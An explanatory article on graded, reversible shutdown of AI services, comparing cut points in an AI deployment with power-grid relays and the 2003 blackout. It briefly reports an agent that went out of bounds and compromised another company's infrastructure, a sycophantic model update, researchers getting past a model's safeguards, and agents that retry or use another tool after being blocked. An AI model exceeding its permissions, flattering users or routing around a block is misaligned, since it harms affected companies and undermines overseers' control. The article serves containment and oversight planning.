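# Graded shutdown of AI infrastructure: containing a misbehaving system without stopping the economy that relies on it

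## How AI services and power grids are run

A graded shutdown stops an AI service in steps. The operator begins with the smallest part that seems to be doing harm, moves to broader parts only if that fails, and can undo each step later. Power companies have long worked this way. When a tree falls on a line, automatic switches disconnect that line and the rest of the grid keeps running. When electricity runs short, operators cut off some districts so that the others keep their supply. An AI service is a trained model that a company runs on many computers and that customers reach over the internet. Switching off the whole service would stop a misbehaving system, but it would also cut off everyone else using it. Collateral damage is the harm a shutdown does to people and services that had no part in the fault.

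*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda published in May 2025, briefly suggests that people working on AI risk should study the power grid. It lists about 400 open questions and was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that sees a high likelihood of catastrophe if AI development stays on its present course. Most of the agenda concerns an "Off Switch" with which governments could halt dangerous AI work worldwide, for decades if necessary, which is a far bigger step than a graded shutdown. In the part on emergencies, Barnett and Scher ask for a review of response plans in other fields. They also ask how fail-safe measures and circuit breakers could stop failures from cascading, and give the stock market, the power grid and software systems as examples. They add that an Off Switch might have levels and that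 false alarms could be costly, but leave all of this for others to study.

Shutting down AI became a political issue in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools rather than only answering questions) had gone out of bounds during a security test and compromised the infrastructure of the startup Hugging Face. Days later, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). By September the phrase was in wide use, and Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, asked several researchers why nobody just makes one. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation answered that it would be easy on a local scale ("You literally unplug a cable") but thought it close to impossible on a global one. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School preferred to speak of "an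 ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system.

*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the debate is misconceived. He argues that AI systems cannot yet take over computers and escape shutdown, so lawmakers should require monitoring instead. Gates may be right about most systems and still miss the difficulty Vermeer raised with Hall, that a company has little incentive to use even a switch that is easy to use, because a shutdown loses it business and disrupts its operations.

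### One request, from the user to the power plant

The economic damage from a shutdown depends on where it breaks the chain between the customer and the AI model. Suppose an insurer uses a model to read claims. When a clerk or an automated agent sends a question about a claim, the insurer's software wraps the text in a request and attaches a credential, a secret string that ties the request to an account. The insurer's administrators control this end of the chain, deciding who holds a credential and which tools an agent may use, such as the claims database or the payment system. Anthropic's *Authentication*, a guide for programmers using its Claude models, describes keys that act for a person and keys that act for a "service account", an identity for shared or automated work. A key of either type stops working once the customer removes the person or account behind it.

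The request then travels to the developer's interface, where the company that made the model accepts or refuses it. In *Automated Dynamic AI Inference Scaling on HPC-Infrastructure*, Trappen, Keßler and colleagues (2025) describe a small version that they built on a German university supercomputer. A gateway checks the key against a database, looks up which servers are running the requested model, forwards the request to one of them and passes the answer back. If no server is ready, the user gets an error code. To reduce the load on the database, the gateway keeps recently checked keys in a memory cache for a limited time. In a design like that, a key that an administrator has just revoked might keep working until the cached copy expires or someone clears the cache. Commercial services are far larger and may differ in the details.

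The inference servers behind the gateway run the trained model to produce outputs. They use specialised chips (GPUs) loaded with the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) describes two phases of this work: "prefill", in which the server processes the user's text, and "decode", in which it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A scheduler fills each batch on a GPU with a mixture of requests in both phases. One chip may therefore be processing the insurer's claim, a student's essay and a fraudster's request at once, and switching it off to stop the fraud would also stop the other two. Anyone who wants to stop a single customer has to do it in software, at the gateway or in the scheduler's queue.

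The developer writes that software but often does not own the machines. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over the next decade to Amazon's chips and cloud infrastructure, while Amazon sells Claude to its own business customers through its Bedrock platform. If the insurer bought its access there, Amazon is both the seller and the owner of much of the hardware, and instructing Anthropic alone might not be enough to close the account. In *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) call whoever has technical control of a given switch the "intervention owner" and warn that this may not be the developer.

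The hardware sits in data centres, whose ownership is also divided. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists a site in Abilene, Texas, that the infrastructure company Crusoe built. The hardware there belongs to the cloud provider Oracle, and the workloads belong to OpenAI. In April 2026 the site had an estimated capacity of 0.6 gigawatts and drew its power partly from gas plants on the premises and partly from the Texas grid. A data centre's electricity supply can therefore have two controllers, the operator of the gas plant and the grid company. Data centres usually also have backup generators, typically diesel, that take over when the main supply fails, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

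Users are not tied to a particular data center. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes roughly ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Because distance adds so little delay, a developer with spare servers in another state can move the insurer's work there, and the clerk may never notice. This move, called failover, keeps the service running for customers when a site closes, but it also means that closing one site may not stop a misbehaving model.

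A deployment is a particular model running for particular users, together with its servers, tools and permissions. A cut point is any place in the chain where somebody can stop the deployment.

### How a grid keeps its balance

A power grid is also a chain with many owners. Commonwealth Associates' *Overview of the North American Electric Power System* counts nearly 3,500 utility organisations running parts of the North American system around the time of the August 2003 blackout. Generators produce electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers raise the voltage to 230,000 or more for long-distance lines, because high voltage wastes less energy as heat, and other transformers lower it again near the customers. Lines called feeders then carry the electricity from a substation to a whole district, which may include houses, shops and perhaps a clinic. An operator who opens the switch at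 the head of a feeder cuts off everyone along it.

Unlike most other networks, a power grid stores very little of what it carries, so power stations have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. Operators read the balance between supply and demand from the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from the corporation that oversees grid reliability there, compares each of the continent's four interconnected regions to one large machine in which every generator turns in step. The machine's speed, and with it the frequency, rises when supply exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds supply.

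NERC also compares the grid to a tank that pumps fill and customers draw water from. The water level represents the frequency, which has to stay within very tight limits. Control devices on most generators respond first, automatically adding power when the frequency drops. Organisations called balancing authorities then match generation to demand, each in its own area, while reliability coordinators monitor the wider region.

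Too much power can endanger a grid just as too little can. In July 2024, a voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia caused 60 data centres to disconnect at once. The Belfer Center at Harvard reports that this left a surplus of 1,500 megawatts and forced emergency adjustments to keep the disruption from spreading. Cutting the power to a data centre to stop an AI model could cause a similar sudden surplus.

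Trouble on a power grid can develop within a few cycles, each a sixtieth of a second, which is too fast for a person to act, so relays and circuit breakers respond automatically. A relay monitors a line or a machine and, when readings pass a set limit, signals a circuit breaker to open the circuit. If the frequency falls very low, relays disconnect whole blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running, which is called automatic load shedding. A badly disturbed grid may also split into "islands", each of which must balance its own supply and demand or lose power. Operators keep a few generators that can start without outside power so that they can restart the grid after a blackout, a process called a black start.

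Disconnecting a faulty line does little good if the remaining lines then fail under the extra load. Grid operators therefore follow what Commonwealth Associates describes as the central principle of grid operation, the "N minus 1 criterion", which requires that the system always be able to lose its most important generator or line and stay within safe limits. After such a loss, operators have at most 30 minutes to return the system to a state that could survive another. They can isolate faulty equipment with little disruption because someone has already paid for spare capacity. An AI service whose servers are all busy has no such reserve, and neither does an insurer that dismissed its claims readers when it adopted an AI model.

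AI operators can control individual requests more precisely than grid operators can control the flow of electricity. Electricity spreads over every available path according to resistance, so grid operators cannot route it to particular customers the way a telephone exchange routes calls. Each request to an AI model includes an API key and the model's name, so a gateway can refuse one request and accept the next.

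### What makes a shutdown graded

A graded shutdown differs from a conventional kill switch in three ways. It is partial, so service continues for some users or functions while it stops for others. It is staged, with the operator setting the order of the steps in advance and each step broader than the last. It is also reversible, so service can resume after any step without being rebuilt.

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that narrow and broad cuts are possible at every level, so a partial shutdown doesn't depend on choosing a particular kind of equipment. A network operator can block one internet address or many, and the owner of a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

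According to Hall's summary, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend or shut down" their systems. These are three levels of severity, but a graded shutdown also needs an order for whose service slows down first, which the list doesn't provide. Some of the tools for this already exist for commercial reasons. Anthropic, for instance, lets customers divide their accounts into workspaces and set a separate limit on requests per minute for each one.

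Choosing the wrong control can make a shutdown harder to reverse. According to Anthropic, an administrator can re-enable a disabled Claude key, but deleting a key is permanent, and archiving a workspace permanently archives all its keys. Someone then has to create new keys and install them in every program that used the old ones. Restarting the servers also takes time. Loading a large model's weights is slow enough that the software of Trappen and colleagues waits 30 minutes for a server to respond before giving up. Restoring the service also doesn't undo the effects of the outage, such as a claim that was not paid on Friday and stayed unpaid over the weekend.

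Containment means keeping a misbehaving system from doing further harm, whether or not anyone switches it off. For example, removing an agent's access to the payment system may contain it while the model goes on answering questions. Even switching off every server the developer runs may not contain the harm if it comes from somewhere else.

### Four kinds of incident

The narrowest possible shutdown depends on where the harm comes from. The simplest case is a single abusive customer, such as someone who uses a sound model for fraud. The operator can close that account without interrupting service for anyone else. Feldgoise and colleagues list several ways to cut off a customer, including blocking their internet address and restricting access at the developer's interface. The customer may return under another name, but cutting off the new account would again affect only that customer.

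A faulty model version is different because its users have done nothing wrong. For example, an update might approve claims that it should reject, and every customer on that version would have the problem at once. The developer can withdraw the update and send requests to the previous version if that version is still available and customers' software still works with it.

An agent can also exceed its permissions, as in the Hugging Face incident. It then does damage in other people's systems, through tools and credentials it was given or obtained along the way. Its operator can stop it, and the owners of the systems it reaches can do so in part. The proposed Act calls this case a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen describes as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Read literally, that definition also covers the faulty version, although withdrawing an update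 is a very different job from tracking an agent through other companies' networks.

The last case is a copy of the model outside its owner's control. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, and requests to such a copy don't pass through the developer's gateway, so the developer can't cut off access to it.

During the first hour, an operator may not know which of the four is happening. Odd traffic from one account could come from a criminal customer, an honest customer whose agent has gone wrong, or someone using a stolen key. Feldgoise and colleagues propose that the person in charge ask where the incident originates, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that the halt worked. A grid operator can answer most of these questions from a control-room screen. For an AI service, the answers may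 be split among an insurer, a developer, a cloud company and a utility that have never rehearsed together.

These practical questions bear on whether operators can stop the harmful part without causing more harm than they prevent. A shutdown can prevent only future harm, because it cannot undo what the system has already done. It also causes losses for everyone it disconnects, and if the alarm was false, those losses bring no benefit.

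## How a grid isolates a fault

A power grid can disconnect a faulty line before anyone in the control room has diagnosed the fault. Engineers decide in advance which readings count as a fault and which circuit breakers should then open, and they build those decisions into devices called relays. If a branch falls against a high-voltage line, for example, electricity flows through the tree to the ground, so the current surges and the voltage drops. A relay at each end of the line measures both and opens the breaker beside it, which cuts off power to the line. The relay can act in less than a tenth of a second, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

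Many breakers then close again automatically, typically within half a second. Most faults on North American lines are temporary, so the fault has often cleared by then. If the short circuit is still there, the relay trips the breaker again and eventually locks it open. GE Vernova's *Line Protection with Overcurrent Relays* points out that clearing a fault quickly limits the damage, which makes the line more likely to be able to go straight back into service.

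Breakers sometimes jam and relays sometimes fail, so engineers give each section of the grid a backup, usually another relay closer to the power station that measures the same surge but responds after a built-in delay. The delay makes the scheme selective, meaning that it disconnects only the smallest part of the grid containing the fault.

### Three relays in a row

A power line might leave a substation and run through three sections, each with a relay and a breaker at its head. Relay A is at the substation, B in the middle and C farthest out. A short circuit beyond C draws current through all three. If all three tripped at once, everyone on the line would lose power because of a fault in the last section. Electrical Engineering Portal's *The basic calculation of transmission line protection* describes the remedy, time grading, in which relays closer to the source have longer delays. For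 example, C could trip after 0.1 seconds, B after 0.4 and A after 0.7.

| Where the fault is | What opens first | Who loses power | If that breaker jams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond C | C, at 0.1 s | The last section | B opens at 0.4 s and the last two sections lose power |
| Between B and C | B, at 0.4 s | The last two sections | A opens at 0.7 s and the whole line loses power |
| Between A and B | A, at 0.7 s | The whole line | A breaker inside the substation has to open, later still |

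The 0.3-second gap gives the outer breaker time to finish opening and allows for some measurement error. If the gap is too short, B may trip while C is still clearing the fault. JoVE, which publishes teaching videos on science and engineering, gives a typical range of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. Engineers also set the current limits so that the relay farthest from the source never needs more current to operate than the relays closer to the source, a rule given in Schneider Electric's *Overcurrent Protection for Phase and Earthfaults*.

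Time grading puts the most stress on equipment near the substation. A fault just past A lasts 0.7 seconds, seven times as long as one beyond C. It also draws the most current, because there is little wire between it and the source to limit the current. Heating rises with the square of the current, so if a fault just past A draws twice the current of one at the far end, it releases 2² × 7 = 28 times as much heat in the same resistance. Each relay added to the chain prolongs a fault in the first section by another 0.3 seconds. Engineers can shorten the delay with relays that trip faster at higher currents. ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook* also describes extra relay stages that trip faster when the fault current is very high.

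Long-distance lines form loops and can carry power in either direction, so a simple chain of delays works less well there. These lines usually use impedance relays, which estimate the distance to a fault by dividing the voltage by the current. The closer the fault, the lower the ratio. A relay's zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips with no added delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little more, and trips after a slight delay. Zone 3 reaches well past the far end and waits one or two seconds before tripping, as a backup in case the protection on a more distant line fails. The zones overlap, so if one relay misses a fault, another can still detect it. But to reach that far, zone 3 has to respond to a fairly small drop in the ratio, and a badly overloaded line can produce the same drop without a fault.

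### Missed trips and false trips

Engineers call a protection scheme dependable if it rarely fails to disconnect a real fault, and secure if it rarely disconnects something healthy. With a single relay and a single limit, improving one usually worsens the other. A low limit catches a faint fault, such as a dry branch that conducts poorly, but may also trip the line on a hot afternoon when air conditioning raises demand. A high limit prevents that false trip but leaves the line connected while the branch burns.

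Adding a second relay reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose each relay misses 1% of faults and trips falsely in 1% of harmless disturbances, independently of the other. If either relay can open the breaker, the pair misses only 0.01% of faults, but false trips almost double, to 1.99%. If both relays must agree, false trips fall to 0.01%, but the pair misses 1.99% of faults. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both errors. Any two of the three relays can open the breaker, so a missed fault or a false trip requires at least two relays to err at once. The probability of each is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

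This arithmetic holds only if the relays fail independently. Three relays with the same wrong setting will all fail in the same way, and voting will not prevent it.

Grid engineers have tended to err on the side of tripping. PSERC (2002), a university research consortium on power systems, concluded that relay designs favoured dependability over the security of the grid as a whole. That choice is reasonable when one line trips at a time, but looks worse when several trip together. A short circuit left burning can destroy expensive equipment, while falsely tripping a single healthy line often does little harm because operators keep enough spare capacity to lose any one line.

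The industry calls missed, late and unnecessary trips "misoperations", and after decades of practice they still amount to roughly one in twenty protection operations. NERC tracks misoperations in each region as a percentage of all protection operations, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* counts 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations on the western grid in the last three months of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* puts the Midwest region's rate at nearly 6% in 2024, its lowest in six years, and projects a similar rate for 2025.

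Most of these errors are false trips, as one would expect of equipment biased towards tripping. *NERC MISOPS*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study for the US Department of Energy, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category in NERC's data. On lines, the study's tables show that the leading cause of unnecessary trips was incorrect settings, an error that voting among identically set relays cannot catch.

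Misoperations are far more common in records of serious trouble. According to RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs*, NERC counted a misoperation in 46 of 70 transmission-related events in 2023 (66%) and 34 of 60 in 2024 (57%). A disturbance is more likely to become a reportable event if a relay has misoperated, so these percentages don't prove that relays perform worse under stress. NERC thinks workshops and task forces probably explain the improvement. In July 2026, NERC (2026) was also preparing its first annual report on misoperations for protection engineers, due by the end of the year.

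### Hidden failures

A misoperation rate covers only relays that had occasion to act, so it can leave out a defective relay on a quiet line for years. Arun Phadke of Virginia Tech and James Thorp of Cornell drew attention to such defects in the 1990s. Their article *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* cites a study which found that relays had played some part in 75% of the major disturbances NERC reported from 1984 to 1988. Commonly, nobody had noticed the defect until the disturbance exposed it. Phadke and Thorp called this a hidden failure.

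Suppose a technician sets the limit on one relay too low. On ordinary days the current stays below even that limit, so the relay seems to work properly. Then lightning strikes a neighbouring line, which trips as it should. Its load shifts onto the line with the faulty setting, and that line trips too. The grid has now lost two lines when operators had planned for it to survive the loss of one.

Phadke, in *Hidden failures in electric power systems*, describes such failures as rare but potentially catastrophic when the grid is under stress. The same disturbance can expose several hidden failures at once, so multiplying their small probabilities as if they were independent understates the risk. PSERC mentions major disturbances that involved six or seven such unlikely events. Chen, Thorp and Dobson (2005) point to the same pattern in disturbances on the western grid in the summer of 1996.

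Phadke and Thorp wanted engineers to identify the lines and substations where a hidden failure would do the most harm, and to add digital equipment there to supervise the existing relays, instead of rebuilding them all.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, hot weather brought high demand to the grid that FirstEnergy ran around Cleveland and Akron in Ohio, though demand stayed below the company's record. At 3:05 p.m. the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures, according to the Task Force.

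By then FirstEnergy's operators had been without alarms for about 50 minutes and did not know it. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. the alarm software had stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. Nothing was set up to warn the operators that the alarms had failed, so they took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. At 2:41 the computer running the software failed, and its programs, including the stalled one, moved automatically to a backup machine, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first machine at 3:08, saw all its programs running and believed that they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms still weren't working.

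Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three 345,000-volt lines serving the area tripped after hitting trees that had grown too tall. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the first was at only 44%. Each time, the relays correctly cleared a real short circuit, and the load moved to the remaining lines.

People outside the control room could tell that something was wrong. The neighbouring utility AEP rang at 2:32 and again at 3:19 about a line that had tripped and reclosed, but FirstEnergy replied that it had no sign of trouble. At 3:42 an operator at the Perry nuclear plant told the control room, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive." FirstEnergy's operators rarely shared such clues with one another, kept separate handwritten logs and suspected that the fault was on somebody else's system. The regional reliability coordinator, MISO, did not discover the loss of the first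 line until that evening. A complete restart of FirstEnergy's computers would have restored the alarms. Technicians and operators discussed a restart after 3:42 but decided against it, partly because the control room would have had even less information while the computers restarted.

The smaller lines now began to overload, sag and fail. At 3:59 p.m. a breaker failure at the West Akron substation took out the five lines still connected there. The Task Force calculated that operators could still have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05:57. That was a little over a fifth of the area's demand, and about a fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts the blackout affected. Before 3:41 a cut of 500 to 1,000 megawatts would probably have been enough.

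The operators had the authority to cut off customers, under reliability rules that were then voluntary and that Congress later made binding. But they did not understand how much trouble they were in, and their plans assumed a shortage of electricity that would develop slowly. FirstEnergy had few breakers that could cut off customers by remote control, and it expected to send out staff to switch groups of customers off and on.

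At 4:05:57 the Sammis-Star line tripped, although nothing had touched it. The current was about 20% above the line's rating, and the voltage at the Star substation had fallen to 90.8% of normal. The relay's reading, the ratio of voltage to current, was therefore about a quarter lower than at rated current and normal voltage (0.908 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.76). This was inside the relay's zone 3, where it was indistinguishable from a distant short circuit. The Task Force wrote that the relay "operated as it was designed to do".

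Over the next five minutes another thirteen important lines tripped in the same way, some of them on zone 2 relays that their owners had set to reach as far as zone 3 relays. Each trip pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 4:10:38 Cleveland lost its last large link to Pennsylvania, and a surge of up to 3,700 megawatts flowed the long way round Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario, to feed Detroit and Cleveland. Relays between Pennsylvania and New York responded to the surge as they would to a fault and cut those lines too. This left the Northeast as an island with too little generation, and it soon broke into smaller ones. Automatic relays finally disconnected customers using about 1,750 megawatts around Cleveland, which would have been more than enough five minutes earlier but could no longer stop the collapse.

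By 4:13 p.m. more than 508 generating units had shut down. The cascade ended where the network was dense enough to absorb the surge, or where a section cut off from the rest of the grid generated enough power for its own customers, as most of New England did. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimated U.S. losses range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The Task Force concluded that the zone 2 and zone 3 relays greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout but did not cause it. An overloaded line can keep running for some time. One near Canton carried 160 to 180% of its normal load for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree. If the relays had left such lines connected, operators might have gained 15 minutes to an hour, though no model could determine how long. FirstEnergy had already missed an hour and a half of clues and might not have used the time well,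 but operators at other companies would have had it too.

### Settings for abnormal days

Selective protection works only because engineers draw its boundaries before a fault occurs. They put a breaker at each boundary and know which customers will lose power when it opens. To stop part of an AI service in the same way, a company would have to decide in advance which customers, tools and servers belong together, and check that it can stop each group without stopping the others.

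A backup should overlap with the protection it backs up, but it must also survive whatever disabled the original. FirstEnergy's spare computer could not, because it took over the program in its stalled state. Two monitors built on the same AI model might similarly miss the same things.

The 2003 blackout showed that relays in good working order can still help a failure spread. Their owners had chosen settings to protect individual lines, and the Task Force found that nobody had coordinated those settings across the Northeast to limit a cascade, or had intended to. Engineers now call the amount of power a line can carry before its relay trips as if there were a fault "loadability", and NERC was still working on guidance about it in 2026. An automatic limit on an AI service would need the same kind of check, because a limit that suits an ordinary week could cut off legitimate customers when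 a rival service fails and all its users arrive at once.

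## Where an AI deployment can be cut, from one session to a whole model

Stopping part of an AI service requires choosing what to restrict and finding whoever can restrict it. On the first task, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists 20 measures a developer could take if a model proves dangerous after its release. The measures draw on the way security teams respond to break-ins and fall into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, removal of capabilities, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. On the second task, Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches, and the owners who control them, by "intervention level", from hardware and buildings to the software and networks through which a model acts. These levels match the layers of real AI systems only roughly.

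O'Brien and colleagues meant their deployment corrections as a set of tools that developers could choose from and combine. A graded shutdown also needs an order of steps. The table lists the cuts roughly from narrowest to widest. The order is only approximate because slowing down every customer affects more people than withdrawing a model version that few of them use.

| Cut point | Who can make the cut | What else stops | How to undo it |
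|---|---|---|---|
| One request or session | The developer, or the customer's own software | Any unfinished task in that session | Start a new session |
| One agent's credentials | The customer, or the service that accepts them | Every other program using the same credentials | Re-enable or replace them |
| One customer account | The developer, or the cloud company that sold the access | All that customer's staff and agents | Reopen the account |
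| One tool or capability | The customer, the developer or the tool's owner | Honest uses of the same tool | Restore the permission |
| The rate of use | The developer or the customer | Nothing entirely, but everyone under the limit slows down | Raise the limit |
| One model version | The developer | Software that depends on that version | Release a corrected version |
| A model for all users | The developer, with any cloud companies that sell it | All work that depends on the model | Restore access, seller by seller |
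| Network access | The owner of the network, the data centre or the customer's firewall | Everything else behind the same address | Remove the block |
| Chips | The owner of the data centre, or whoever authorises the chips | All work on those chips | Restart them and reload the model |

### Requests, agents and accounts

A developer can refuse a single request at its gateway, or end a session, within seconds. This may not stop a faulty agent for long, because many programs retry automatically after an error, and an agent that retries will open a new session and carry on. Ending a session halfway through a task can also do harm. If the insurer's agent has marked a claim as paid but has not yet sent the money, the policyholder will wait for a payment that nobody knows is missing.

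Revoking the agent's credentials also prevents new sessions. The customer can do this, and so can the service that accepts the credentials, which may notice the problem first. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that after the July incident OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have its agents' credentials revoked, and learned that the credentials had already stopped working. The victim of an intrusion can therefore sometimes cut off an agent before the company running it realizes the agent is its own.

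Salesforce's MuleSoft business has developed a product for these narrow cuts, called "Agent Kill Switch". According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the order to stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But such software can presumably block only the credentials it has on record, so an agent with an unrecorded key to another company's service might keep using that service.

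Closing a whole account is quick, easy to reverse and well suited to a criminal customer. It works poorly for an honest company with one bad agent, because it also stops everything else the company runs on the model. It can also cut off the customer's own users. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers can identify paying customers more easily than "second-order users", the people who use an app that a customer has built on the model. If one user of a tutoring app asks for help with malware, the developer may see only the app company's account, and closing it would cut off every pupil. To block only that user, the developer needs the app company either to pass on an identifier for each user or to do the blocking.

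With an allowlist, the developer instead keeps customers it has named in advance connected and cuts off everyone else, which helps when the culprits are numerous or unknown. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers have found a way past a model's safety filters, and the developer considers keeping its approved customers online. It decides against this because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue from there.

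### Tools, capabilities and speed

The insurer can take away its agent's payment tool in minutes if each tool has its own permissions. O'Brien and colleagues list broader measures that a developer can take, including preventing a model from browsing the web or calling other programs, stopping it from setting itself new sub-goals, and reducing how much text it can consider at once. Feldgoise and colleagues mention blocking a "harness", the software around a model that lets it work as an agent.

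A tool restriction fails when another tool gives the agent the same access. An agent that has lost the payment program may still be able to reach the bank's website through a web browser. The payment system's owner can block this workaround by refusing the agent's requests at the payment system, whichever program they come from.

Filters are narrower still, since they block particular kinds of output, such as malware or the genome of a virus. They take longer to introduce than a change of permissions because engineers have to build and test them, and they miss some harmful output and block some harmless output.

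Limiting the rate of use slows harm without stopping it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest capping the number of prompts, users, calls a model makes to other software, or applications built on the model. In another of their scenarios, a developer raises the hourly limit on prompts, and thousands of people discover they can now run agents continuously. Some use the agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except a few safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit again several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other restrictions.

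How long a rate limit delays a harm depends on how many requests the harm takes. Suppose a runaway agent makes 600 requests an hour and needs 1,200 to finish copying a customer database. It would finish in two hours, but a cap of 60 requests an hour would stretch that to 20 hours, which gives staff a working day to find the agent. The cap would not stop a fraudulent payment that takes one request. It would also slow honest users who make 600 requests an hour by a factor of ten, although someone who asks five questions an hour would not notice.

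### Returning to an earlier version

In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after an update made it excessively flattering. By the company's account, it released the update on 25 April and had concluded by the 27th that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On the 28th it began the rollback, which it spread over about 24 hours to avoid introducing new faults. Users had a working service throughout, so the collateral damage was small.

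The rollback was easy because OpenAI still had a working earlier version and most people were using the model for conversation, where changing versions breaks little. In other cases the old version may share the fault. O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing several versions at once when the developer can't tell whether reverting would help.

Their final group, shutdown, includes decommissioning, which does not belong in a graded shutdown because it permanently destroys the model or its data. Withdrawing a model from the market leaves the weights intact, so the developer can bring it back.

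### Two models withdrawn from everyone

The clearest recent case of a full withdrawal began with an order to cut off only some users. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Less than seven hours later, Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer, as Kahn (2026) reported at 12:25 a.m. the next day in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

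The government restricted access by nationality, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans lost access because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic could cut off one model without the others, so Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models stayed available.

Anthropic disputed the need for any of this. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Whether or not the danger was real, customers who had no part in it lost the service. By 16 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) was reporting frustration in the cybersecurity and technology industries.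 Some of those customers wanted the models to find and fix security holes, so the cut also interrupted defensive work.

Restoring access took much longer than removing it. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, in effect creating an allowlist. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the order. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those platforms to re-enable it.

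By then Anthropic had trained a better classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases and passes each blocked request to Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Narrowing the cut from every user to one type of request took more than two weeks of work, so a remedy this narrow may not exist in the first hours of an incident.

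The models were three days old when they disappeared, so few customers can have depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues likewise note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay in 2016 after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica in 2022 after three days, both before many other products relied on them. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies have used for a year would do far more damage, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will become less willing to do it.

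A service can cut off a country more easily than a nationality, because it can estimate where a user is from their internet address. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes how Italy's data protection authority responded to a data breach in 2023. The authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report on remedies. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it that spring after fixing several of the violations. The block matched the order only roughly, since an Italian in Paris would have kept access and a French tourist in Rome would have lost it, but it was a much closer match than a worldwide shutdown.

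### Networks and chips

A network block leaves the model running but stops messages from reaching it. Removing the block restores the service at once, because no weights have to be reloaded. But internet addresses don't reliably identify people. An entire office may share one, as may many customers of the same cloud company, and a determined user can switch to another. Disconnecting a whole data centre would also shut out the engineers who run it remotely, unless they have a separate emergency connection.

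Feldgoise and colleagues also list disconnecting chips as a way to stop a malicious customer. On shared servers this would be a bad choice, because it would interrupt everyone else on the chip, and the scheduler might then send that customer's next request to another chip. Disconnecting chips makes more sense when a customer rents whole machines, or when somebody has taken over a group of servers and their software can no longer be trusted. Cutting the electricity is even blunter and has its own difficulties.

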